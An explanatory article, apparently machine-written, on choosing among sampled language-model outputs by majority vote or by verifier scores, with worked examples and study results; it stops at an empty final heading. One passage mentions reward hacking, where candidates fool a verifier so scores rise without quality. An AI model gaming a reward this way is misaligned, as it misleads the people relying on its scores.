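# Choosing among sampled AI outputs by majority vote or by verifier

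## The selection problem and a worked example

A large language model rarely writes the same text twice in response to the same prompt. Many systems use this variation by running a prompt several times and returning one of the outputs to the user. Choosing which one to return is the selection problem. The methods for it fall into two families. One returns the most common answer among the outputs. The other scores each output, using a trained model, a software test or a language model acting as judge, and returns the one with the highest score.

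The choice matters because a model that can solve a problem often solves it only some of the time. If two of its ten attempts are right, the system still has to identify them.

### Why one prompt gives many outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, and software called the decoder picks the next token. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy customer-service agent with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The software divides each score by a setting called the temperature, takes the exponential of the result, and divides each exponential by their total so that the probabilities sum to one. At temperature 1, the four tokens get probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

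A greedy decoder always takes the most probable token, so this agent would look up the customer's order every time. A sampling decoder picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the agent would escalate the case instead about one time in five. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of the most likely token to 0.869, while raising the temperature to 2 reduces that probability to 0.453. The model computes its next scores from text that includes the chosen token, so one early difference can change the rest of a solution.

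Greedy decoding doesn't remove all variation in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt about Richard Feynman at temperature zero gave 80 distinct outputs. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The cause was the load on the server, which changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers and so changes the rounding. People who want varied outputs on purpose set the temperature above zero.

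### Coverage rises, but the user gets one output

Each complete output is called a candidate, and N is the number of candidates drawn. For a mathematics problem, a candidate usually contains some reasoning and then a final answer, the short result requested. A small program extracts the final answer from the text. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted their models to finish with "The answer is" and, for arithmetic, took the first number after those words.

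If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of N candidates is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 5%, that chance is 40% with ten candidates and over 99% with a hundred. Coverage, also written pass@N, is the share of problems in a test set with at least one correct candidate. Researchers measure it by drawing one large pool of candidates per problem and calculating what fraction of the subsets of size N contain a correct one.

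Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that coverage over a whole test set climbs more slowly than the formula predicts from the average success rate. Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time. The average is 45.5%, for which the formula gives nearly 100% coverage after ten candidates. The true figure is about 55%, because the hard problem still has less than a 10% chance of a correct candidate.

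Even so, coverage can keep rising over thousands of candidates. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 candidates per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Coverage was 82.9% at 100 candidates and 98.44% at 10,000. To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, the team read the reasoning in 105 candidates with correct answers on GSM8K, a set of easier school word problems, and judged over 90% of it valid.

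Coverage need not reach 100%, though. Brown and colleagues also tested the Pythia models, an older open family, on competitive programming, and the models solved no problems even with 10,000 attempts at each. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5's coverage on a set of very hard mathematics problems seemed to flatten out below 50% over 32 runs. That result covers only one model, since overtaken, and the first version of the test. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists corrections to 123 problems in the lower tiers alone.

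Coverage is a ceiling for any method that only selects, since such a method cannot return a correct candidate that was never drawn, and methods can fall well short of it. In the MATH experiment, coverage rose by more than 15 points, but the largest gain from any selection method that Brown and colleagues tried was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Bay and Yearick analysed a public set of 256 candidates for each of 500 MATH problems, drawn from an even smaller Llama model. A single candidate was right about 27% of the time and the most common answer was right on 45% of problems, while coverage was 88%. Majority vote therefore missed an available correct candidate on about 43% of problems.

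The gap closes when a program can reliably check every candidate. Brown and colleagues had a coding model try to fix a set of real software faults, and the share it fixed rose from 15.9% with one attempt per fault to 56% with 250. They counted a fault as fixed if any attempt passed the benchmark's own grading tests, which are more dependable than any check most users have.

### The methods, defined

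A majority vote groups the candidates by final answer and returns the most frequent answer. It is also called self-consistency, the name Wang and colleagues gave it. Despite the name "majority", the winner only needs more votes than any other answer and can have well under half of the total. In Bay and Yearick's data, the correct answer was the most common on 45% of problems but had more than half of the candidates on only 20%. Wrong answers often scatter, so a correct answer with a third of the votes can still win.

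A verifier is anything that scores or accepts a candidate without access to the reference answer. For example, a test suite is a verifier that runs a candidate program and records whether it passes. Best-of-N draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest verifier score.

Reward models are models trained to act as verifiers. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole candidate. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines this score as the probability that the final answer is correct, given the question and the full response. A process reward model scores each reasoning step, given the question and the steps before it. Best-of-N needs a single number per candidate, so the step scores must be combined. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) multiplied them to get the probability that every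 step is correct. Four steps scored at 0.95 each give a candidate score of about 0.81.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade candidates one at a time (pointwise) or compare them two at a time (pairwise). *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) used both methods. The judge marked each candidate right or wrong many times, and the average became the candidate's score. When the leading candidates scored within 5% of one another and disagreed on the answer, the judge compared them in pairs.

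### Eight candidates, two wrong choices

Suppose a model produces eight candidate solutions to a math problem, and a verifier gives each a score between 0 and 1. The correct answer is B.

| Final answer | Number of candidates | Verifier scores |
|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 4 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.25, 0.40 |
| B (correct) | 3 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 |
| C (wrong) | 1 | 0.95 |

The majority vote returns A, which has four votes, while the other two answers have three and one. Best-of-N returns C, whose single candidate has the highest score of the eight. Both selections are wrong, even though the problem counts as solved in any measure of coverage. Picking a candidate at random would have been right three times in eight.

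The vote fails because it is right only when the correct answer is the most common one. Here A, the leading wrong answer (the incorrect answer the model gives most often), is one candidate ahead of B. If one of the A candidates had been B, the vote would have returned B. The result depends on the margin between the correct answer and the leading wrong answer, and that margin can shrink even as the model gets better at producing correct answers. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) documents a case of this with power sampling, a technique that reshapes the model's probabilities with an exponent. Power sampling raised the total probability of correct answers but raised that of the leading wrong answer by more.

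Best-of-N assumes instead that the top-scored candidate is correct. The verifier in the example is fairly good. Of the fifteen possible pairs of a correct and a wrong candidate, it scores the correct one higher in twelve. All three errors involve C, a false positive (a wrong candidate with a high score). Without C, best-of-N would have returned B. One bad score out of eight is therefore enough to make best-of-N return a wrong answer, if that score is the highest.

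Drawing more candidates gives more chances for such an error. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that accuracy with their smaller verifier rose up to 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall. They attributed the decline to candidates that fool the verifier. This is an early example of what researchers now call reward hacking, where selecting more strongly for a high score raises the score but not the quality.

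A lone high scorer is sometimes correct. Zhao and colleagues describe a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, on which they drew 200 candidates from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The answer "1" came up 124 times and the correct answer, 601, came up once, so a majority vote returns "1". The verifier gave the correct candidate a score of 98% and none of the 124 more than 36%, so taking the top scorer got the problem right. As in the table, one candidate scored far above a large group, but here that candidate was correct. Counts and scores alone don't distinguish the two cases, so one has to know how far to trust the verifier on problems of that kind.

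Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* that the difficulty is that a verifier can improve on a vote only if it agrees with the majority when the majority is right and finds the minority answer when the majority is wrong. In the example, the scores and the counts both hold useful information about B. This is the reason for using hybrids such as the weighted vote, where each candidate counts in proportion to its score.

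### Where the methods came from

Both families took their present form within about two years. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K and trained a verifier on it. They sampled 100 candidates for each training problem, labelled each by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second model to predict the label. At test time they sampled 100 candidates and returned the one the verifier scored highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. In 2022 Wang and colleagues at Google showed that voting could improve accuracy substantially without any additional training. A vote over 40 candidates raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI applied verification to individual reasoning steps, using a distinction between outcome and process supervision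 that Uesato and colleagues had drawn the year before. They collected 800,000 human labels on reasoning steps and trained a process reward model on them. Best-of-N with this model solved 78.2% of a 500-problem subset of MATH, more than either an outcome reward model or a majority vote. Human labels are expensive, and *LeanPRM* (2026) traces later efforts to derive step labels automatically, for instance by measuring how often sampled continuations of a step reach the right answer.

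### Answers that can be compared

Majority voting requires a way to tell whether two candidates give the same answer. Wang and colleagues limit their method to problems whose final answer comes from a fixed set, and suggest that open text would need a measure of whether two outputs agree or contradict each other. Even mathematics requires care, since the same number can be written as "1/2" or "0.5". Bay and Yearick had to leave the vote out of one of their MATH comparisons because their extraction program could read only plain numbers.

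Some outputs seldom match exactly, but the distance between them can be measured. *ScaleDiag* (2026) covers models that locate the point on a screen an instruction refers to. Two correct clicks on one button rarely have the same coordinates, so the paper used the medoid, the candidate closest to all the others, instead of a vote. With eight candidates, coverage was 5.1 to 11.0 points above the accuracy of greedy decoding, depending on the model. Choosing the medoid changed accuracy by −1.4 to +0.3 points. The medoid favours the largest cluster of clicks, so, like a vote, it does poorly when correct candidates are rare.

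Candidates written in code or prose don't match exactly, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between them. Two programs can do the same job without sharing a line, and two good replies to a letter may not share a sentence. Under exact matching, eight such candidates would get one vote each. Best-of-N avoids this problem because a verifier can score each program or reply on its own.

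## Voting on the final answer

In a majority vote, a short program draws N candidates, extracts the final answer from each, converts the answers to a standard form and counts them. If two answers tie for the lead, the program applies a tie-breaking rule.

### From candidates to a count

Errors can arise before the votes are counted. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) asked eleven open models to put each final answer inside a box command, which a program can find easily. They discarded candidates with no readable answer and report that this helped some of the weaker models.

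Normalising the answers (rewriting them in a standard form) prevents one value's votes from being split between different spellings. Suppose 40% of candidates give the correct answer, half in one spelling and half in another. Without normalisation, each spelling gets 20% of the votes and loses to a wrong answer with 30%. A format check can also remove answers that can't be right. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, yet on one 2025 problem the most frequent answer from Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was 60671. The correct answer, 237, appeared in 28% of the candidates.

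Komiyama and colleagues break ties at random. Under that rule, a vote over two candidates is exactly as accurate as a single candidate, because either the two agree or one is picked at random. Voting can therefore improve accuracy only with three or more candidates.

### The most probable answer wins, right or wrong

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 40% of the time, the leading wrong answer 30% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. Each new candidate raises the correct answer's lead over the leading wrong answer by one with probability 0.4, lowers it by one with probability 0.3, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The lead grows by 0.1 per candidate on average, with a variance of 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.1² = 0.69. After N candidates, the expected lead is 0.1N and its standard deviation is about 0.83√N. A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation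 approximates the chance that the correct answer is ahead, counting a tie as half a win.

| Candidates | Expected lead | Standard deviation | Correct answer ahead (40% against 30%) | Correct answer ahead (30% against 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 73% | 27% |
| 100 | 10 | 8.3 | 89% | 11% |
| 400 | 40 | 16.6 | 99% | 1% |

The last column swaps the two shares, so the wrong answer is more probable and the second column gives its lead over the correct one. A single candidate is then right 30% of the time. A vote over 25 candidates is right slightly less often, and a vote over 400 is almost always wrong, even though coverage passes 99.9% at 25 candidates.

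*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves the general statement from the law of large numbers. As N grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of giving it. The chance that the correct answer beats a given wrong one therefore goes to 1 if the correct answer is more probable, to 0 if it is less probable, and to one half if they are equally probable. For finite N, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) shows that if the model has M possible answers and the most probable leads the next by Δ, the vote returns the most probable one with probability at least 1 − (M − 1)e^(−NΔ²/2). This bound is conservative. With four possible answers and a gap of 0.1, it is 98% at 1,000 candidates but only 59% at 400.

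As the number of candidates grows, the accuracy of majority voting on a test set converges on the share of problems whose most probable answer is correct. Komiyama and colleagues call this limit best-of-∞ and estimate it from at least 80 candidates per problem. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a single candidate from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was right 74.4% of the time, and the limit was 90.0%. In the limit, each problem is either always solved or never solved. Voting solves one problem on which only 20% of the candidates were correct, because the wrong answers were scattered. It fails on another where 16% were correct but a wrong answer was more common. The gain varies a lot. Datarus-R1-14B went from 37.0% to 60.0% on the same contest, while MetaStone-S1-32B went only from 94.7% to 95.0% on the 500-problem subset of MATH.

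In the data that Bay and Yearick analysed, the small Llama model's majority-vote accuracy on that subset changed little between about 64 and 256 candidates. The 256 candidates for a problem typically contained only about thirteen different answers. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B's majority-vote accuracy levelled off at 87%, while coverage reached 100%. More sampling can't close such a gap when the candidates share an error.

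### How many candidates a vote needs

Close votes need more candidates to settle. The expected lead grows in proportion to N, while the random variation around it grows only as √N, so the lead exceeds the variation once N is around 1/Δ². Halving the gap Δ therefore quadruples the number of candidates needed. By the same normal approximation, a 95% chance that the more likely answer is ahead takes about 190 candidates at 40% against 30%, and about 750 at 37.5% against 32.5%.

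*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves this scaling and compares it with best-of-N. It shows that 2 log(1/δ)/Δ² candidates are enough for a vote to be right with probability 1 − δ, while 2 log(1/δ)/Δ are enough for best-of-N. For a gap Δ of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, these bounds are about 600 candidates for the vote and 60 for best-of-N. The paper also constructs a case with two nearly equal answers in which a vote over 1/Δ² candidates or fewer still fails with a fixed probability.

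Best-of-N does so well here because the proof gives it a perfect verifier. Huang, Li and colleagues assume that the reward is highest only at the correct answer, so best-of-N succeeds whenever at least one of the N candidates is correct. The correct answer's probability is at least Δ, so about 1/Δ draws are enough to find one. They also assume that the correct answer is the model's most probable answer, and they justify the verifier on the grounds that the model's own answer probabilities would then be a suitable reward function. But a system that draws samples doesn't know those probabilities. The vote has to estimate them, which is why it needs about 1/Δ² samples. The theorem therefore shows how much a perfect verifier would help, and it doesn't cover a real verifier with false positives.

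The 1/Δ figure is also a worst case. The number of candidates a perfect verifier needs depends on how often the correct answer appears, regardless of the runner-up's share. In the 40/30 example, it needs six candidates for a 95% chance of success. If the shares are swapped, it needs nine, while a majority vote can't reach 95% with any number of candidates.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

The N needed depends on a gap that nobody knows in advance, so a fixed N draws too many candidates on easy problems and too few on close ones. Adaptive rules draw one candidate at a time and check the counts. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) describes an early rule that Aggarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023. The rule uses only the counts for the top two answers, starts from a uniform prior over how they split the votes, and stops when the leader is likely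 enough to be the true favourite. With a threshold of 95%, sampling stops after four unanimous candidates, when the probability is 96.9%, but continues at a count of four to one, when it is 89.1%.

Komiyama and colleagues consider all the answers, including ones that have not appeared yet. After each candidate, their program draws 1,000 sets of answer probabilities that are plausible given the counts so far, with a small extra weight for unseen answers. Let P be the fraction of these sets in which the current leader is the most probable answer, and s the number of distinct answers seen. The program computes s × P/(1 − P), which approximates a Bayes factor, a measure of how strongly the data support one hypothesis over another. If three answers have appeared and the leader is the most probable in 950 of the 1,000 sets, the factor is 3 × 0.95/0.05 = 57. Sampling stops when the factor reaches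 a chosen threshold or the number of candidates reaches a cap, which was 100 in the experiments.

On the MATH subset with GPT-OSS-20B, this rule needed an average of three candidates to match a fixed vote over ten, and about ten to match a fixed vote over 100. It saved a smaller share of tokens, because it mostly skips candidates on easy problems, where solutions are short. Problems with close votes still need many candidates, and the paper's bound on the stopping time grows as 1/Δ².

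A system with access to the model's probabilities can settle those with fewer candidates. In *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read the probability of every option at the end of each candidate's reasoning, whereas an ordinary vote records only the option chosen. They tested this on 90 multiple-choice questions, flattening the model's probabilities to narrow the gap between the leading options. As the typical gap fell from 0.61 to 0.10, the number of candidates needed per question rose from 46 to 1,733 for a rule that counted answers, and from 25 to 77 for theirs. Accuracy stayed between 70% and 73% for both rules. The extra candidates helped identify the answer the model favours, but that answer was wrong about as often as before.

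Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *BARS* about their own rule, which identifies a wrong favourite with the same confidence as a right one. They add a third option, which is to refuse to answer when the budget looks too small to separate the top answers. With a small Qwen model on MATH, the system got 82.5% of the questions it answered right, but it refused about half of the difficult ones. This suits systems that can pass hard questions to a person or a stronger model.

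Adaptive stopping also lets a provider commit fraud when it runs the vote and bills for each candidate. Qiu and colleagues show that, once the stopping rule is met, the provider can draw one more candidate and, if its answer differs from the last one's, insert it just before the last. If the rule would not have stopped the vote at the inserted candidate, every candidate in the longer list appears necessary. The trick works best when the top two answers are close.

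### Mixing several models in one vote

Komiyama and colleagues extend the vote to several models. The system picks a model at random, with fixed weights, to generate each candidate, then counts all the answers together. With a single candidate, it is best to put all the weight on the most accurate model. This is no longer the best choice with many candidates, because votes from a weaker model can stop a wrong answer from winning when the stronger model gives that answer most often.

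For example, the correct answer to problem 30 of AIME 2025 is 240. GPT-OSS-20B gave it 16% of the time, less often than its most common answer, 188. Phi-4-reasoning gave 240 in 30% of its candidates, more than any other answer. Alone, the two models have limits of 90.0% and 83.3%. A mixture with 70% of the weight on GPT-OSS-20B reaches 93.3%, a gain of one problem in thirty. On problem 15, both models had the same most common answer, 147, which is wrong, and neither ever gave the correct one, so no mixture of the two can solve it.

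Finding good weights is easier in the limit of infinitely many samples than at a fixed number of samples. For each problem, the weights that make the correct answer win form a region with flat sides, and the best weights lie inside as many of these regions as possible. Standard software for mixed-integer linear programs (optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers) can find these weights for about ten models and a thousand problems. Tuning requires problems with known answers, and the weights don't always work as well on other problems. With weights tuned on AIME 2024, the mixture matched or beat its best member on AIME 2025 in 106 of 165 three-model combinations and did worse in the other 59.

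### Five candidates: the vote against judges and reward models

The paper also compares selection methods on the same sets of five candidates. The judge was the model that wrote the candidates, and it read the last 5,000 characters of reasoning from each. The reward models ranked near the top of a public leaderboard in September 2025. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The figures are percentages of problems solved, averaged over 16 trials.

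| Method | GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2025 | GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA-Diamond | Phi-4-reasoning, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-30B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 91.0 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 92.7 |
| Majority vote | 85.4 | 70.1 | 76.7 | 88.8 |
| Judge, all five at once | 81.3 | 69.1 | 72.9 | 88.1 |
| Judge, in pairs | 82.9 | 70.2 | – | 87.5 |
| Reward model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 79.8 | 68.4 | 70.4 | 89.4 |
| Reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 80.0 | 68.4 | 70.6 | 89.4 |
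| Random choice | 76.3 | 67.7 | 64.0 | 86.0 |

The margins of error are one to three points either way, so the vote is clearly ahead of the reward models for GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-reasoning on AIME, but its differences from the judges are less certain. In the other two columns the methods are too close to separate, although the reward models score slightly higher for Qwen3-30B. The large gap between vote and coverage on GPQA-Diamond arises partly because the questions are multiple choice, and five random guesses among four options would include the right one 76% of the time.

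A stronger judge that read every candidate in full might have done better. But the judges and reward models in this comparison used extra computation and the vote used almost none, so the vote would look better in a comparison at equal compute.

### The case for voting

Voting requires no trained verifier, labelled data or second model, so it works on a new model as soon as it is released, provided the answers can be compared. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) recommends voting when reward scores are unreliable or take a lot of resources to produce.

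Komiyama and colleagues add that voting resists reward hacking. Only a candidate's final answer counts, so a persuasive wrong solution gets one vote like any other. In the eight-candidate example, the wrong answer C, which won best-of-N, came last in the vote. Such an answer can win a vote only if the model produces it more often than the correct one.

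## When samples agree on a wrong answer

Agreement among a model's candidates is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses, who are unlikely to make the same mistake separately. The candidates all come from the same weights, training data and prompt, so whatever leads one astray, such as a misleading phrase in the question or a common misconception in the training data, can lead the others to the same wrong answer.

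### Independent draws from one distribution

The candidates are independent in a narrow statistical sense. Each is drawn from the model's probabilities for that prompt, and one draw has no effect on the next. Bay and Yearick measured almost no extra dependence between attempts at the same problem. But independence doesn't help when the model favours a wrong answer.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement on wrong answers this explains. They used data with several votes on each question, each over 32 or 50 candidates. For each vote that a wrong answer won, they used the other votes on that question to estimate how often the model gives each answer. They then simulated new votes by drawing answers independently at those rates. For five open-weight models, wrong winners received almost exactly the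 same share of the votes in the simulation as in the real data, on both AIME and GPQA-Diamond. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond but only 59–78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 data came from 53 people who each wrote their own prompts, so the model's preferences may have varied from one vote to the next. A simulation that allowed for such variation produced more agreement than the real votes showed.

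For the same reason, repeated sampling can reveal only so much about a model's accuracy. Bay and Yearick use a formula from survey statistics, where interviewing ten members of one household reveals less than interviewing ten strangers. If ρ is the correlation in correctness between two attempts at the same problem, n attempts provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, which they call the correlation ceiling. At a ρ of 0.1, a thousand attempts provide about as much information as ten independent ones.

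The correlation arises mainly because some problems are harder than others. For the earlier pair of problems, one solved 90% of the time and the other 1%, ρ is about 0.8 and the ceiling is 1.25. Adding problems is therefore a better way to make a benchmark score more precise than adding attempts. The correlation ceiling applies only to measuring accuracy. Voting has a separate limit, the best-of-∞ accuracy described earlier, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling. It depends on whether the wrong candidates give the same answer or different ones.

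### The collision index

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures agreement among wrong candidates with a collision index, the probability that two wrong candidates drawn at random from the same problem give the same answer. If n candidates are wrong and n_a of them give answer a, the index is the sum of n_a(n_a − 1) over all wrong answers, divided by n(n − 1).

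In the earlier example with eight candidates, three gave the correct answer B, four gave A and one gave C. Five candidates were wrong, so the denominator is 5 × 4 = 20. A contributes 4 × 3 = 12 and C contributes nothing, which gives an index of 0.6. If the errors had been more scattered, with two of the five wrong candidates giving A and the other three each giving a different answer, the index would have been 2/20 = 0.1. B would then have won the vote with three candidates, even though the model was still right only three times in eight.

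Wrong candidates often share the same answer. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) drew 200 candidates for each of 128 MATH and 128 AIME problems. On the MATH problems where the most common answer was wrong, that answer accounted for 65–87% of all wrong candidates, depending on the model. On the corresponding AIME problems, the range was 20–63%.

### Reasoning concentrates errors but leaves fewer of them

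Models trained to write long chains of reasoning also differ from other models in ways such as size and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that can run with reasoning on or off, and kept the weights, sampling settings and grading the same in both modes. These two models, in each mode, and four others answered 1,171 problems eight times each, producing 74,944 samples. The problems came from five benchmarks, including AMC, a contest easier than AIME, and MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions on many subjects.

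Each cell in the table gives the value with reasoning off, then on. A problem is "mostly wrong" if fewer than half of its candidates are correct, which usually means three or fewer of eight.

| Benchmark | Collision index, 8B | Collision index, 32B | Mostly wrong problems, 8B | Mostly wrong problems, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH subset | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11.4% → 3.4% | 11.8% → 3.0% |
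| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 79.8% → 17.0% | 78.7% → 13.9% |
| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 30.5% → 6.0% | 31.4% → 4.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47.0% → 33.9% | 38.8% → 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21.4% → 15.0% | 18.6% → 11.4% |

The collision index rose in all ten comparisons. If the switch had no effect, the chance of ten rises would be about one in a thousand. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because the ten comparisons involve only two sets of weights. The individual differences are also imprecise, and four of them have 95% intervals that include zero.

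Althoubi also checked whether a selection effect could produce the rise. Reasoning removes most of the errors, and the problems that remain may be the ones with an especially tempting wrong answer. When the analysis included only problems where both modes had at least two errors, the index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems. The median rise was 0.124, compared with 0.133 in the original analysis. On multiple-choice questions, a bias towards options in certain positions can't explain the rise either, because both modes used the same weights and the same options.

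On the MATH subset, voting over eight candidates instead of taking one removed about a quarter of the errors, both for the four reasoning models and for the four others. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others, because the reasoning models had far fewer errors to correct. Althoubi attributes the similar error reduction to two effects that roughly cancel. Reasoning makes wrong candidates more likely to agree, which makes voting less effective, but it also leaves fewer problems where most candidates are wrong, and a vote nearly always succeeds when most are right. The average share of mostly wrong problems fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

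Voting may well work less often within that smaller set. When only a minority of the candidates were correct, the vote still found the correct answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, but there were too few such problems to rule out chance. Agreement was also a slightly worse guide to correctness with reasoning on. On the MATH subset, a correct answer from the 8B model had more agreement than a wrong one about 95% of the time with reasoning off and about 92% with it on. Turning reasoning on still makes the final answers much more accurate.

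### Hard questions, and warning signs that fail

Of the five benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond had the smallest relative fall in mostly wrong problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models without a reasoning mode on the benchmark's 198 questions, drawing 64 candidates per question. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. On most of these questions, as in the earlier example with shares of 30% and 40%, the model gives a wrong answer more often than the correct one.

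Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting lowered accuracy a little on many questions the model usually got wrong and raised it a lot on a smaller number. Voting lowered accuracy on so many questions largely because they were hard for these models. When the vote is wrong, it lowers accuracy on almost every question the model sometimes answers correctly, and the vote was wrong on 63% of questions for Qwen and 69% for Llama.

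Accuracy could be higher if a system voted only on the questions where voting helps. Bahuguna estimates that choosing the best number of candidates for each question would raise accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These estimates are a few points too high, because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number and to score it. Bahuguna then tested whether three signals that take little compute could identify which questions to vote on.

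The first rule used agreement. It drew eight candidates, accepted the most common answer if at least 75% agreed on it, and otherwise voted over 64. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, about the same as always voting over 64, with about a third fewer candidates. Agreement is a poor guide on these questions. When at least 75% of candidates agreed, the answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, where guessing would give 25%. Bahuguna leaves the reason open, and Althoubi proposes error concentration as the explanation.

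Token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, failed because the rule averaged it over the whole candidate. Only one of the candidate's roughly 600 tokens is the answer letter, so the average mostly reflected how predictable the prose was.

Measuring confidence at the answer letter avoids that problem, but confidence was almost equally high whichever letter a candidate gave. Even when a candidate's letter differed from the majority's, the model typically favored it over the next most likely letter by odds of hundreds of millions to one. Apparently, the reasoning has already determined the answer by the time the model writes the letter.

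A confidence signal can look useful across many questions and still not help a vote, which has to choose among answers to the same question. In Bahuguna's test of this signal, 82% of correct candidates and 76% of wrong ones exceeded a high confidence threshold across all the questions. The difference disappeared when Bahuguna compared candidates for the same question. The overall gap arose because the model was more confident on easier questions. Other signals may do better. In 2025, Taubenfeld and colleagues, whom Bahuguna credits with distinguishing these two comparisons, found that every confidence signal they tested helped to some extent to tell correct from wrong answers to the same question.

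### Facts and forecasts

The studies described so far used questions that call for calculation or reasoning. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked whether polling also makes models more truthful about facts, common sense and future events. They tested five open models on yes-or-no questions, drawing 25 samples per question for each way of asking. The questions came from BoolQ (factual questions), Com2Sense (whether a scenario makes sense), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level problems) and a new set about events after the models' training data ended.

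Voting used 25 times the compute of a single answer but brought no consistent gain. Depending on the model, it changed accuracy by −0.1 to +5.9 points on BoolQ and by −3.1 to +1.6 points on Humanity's Last Exam. On the forecasting questions, every method did about as well as guessing. Pooling all five models' votes didn't help consistently either.

The question sets were small, with 100 questions each and only 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, and the margins of error on BoolQ were about eight to ten points either way, so gains of a few points could have gone unnoticed. Yes-or-no questions are also hard for a plain vote, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable setting for polling. With only two possible answers, all the wrong votes go to the same one, so a correct answer with 40% of the votes always loses. The forecasting result is also what one would expect if the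 models had no useful information about the events.

Researchers also tried the "surprisingly popular" rule, which is designed for cases where most people are wrong. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the rule selects the answer that gets more votes than predicted. Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. 80% of people say yes and expect 95% to agree with them. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg but expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 92% but its actual share is 80%, so the rule selects "no". This works if a well-informed minority knows that others will be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the opposite of the rule's selection was right 80% of the time, while on the other question sets the opposite choice did no better than chance. The models were good at predicting which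 answer would be popular, but their predictions did not show which answer was true.

The version of the study published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, is titled *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. Its summary allows one use for agreement, as a warning that a question may need a search for evidence or a human check. People usually check the answers on which a model disagrees with itself, but strong agreement can accompany a wrong answer when models share a misconception.

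### When agreement certifies an answer

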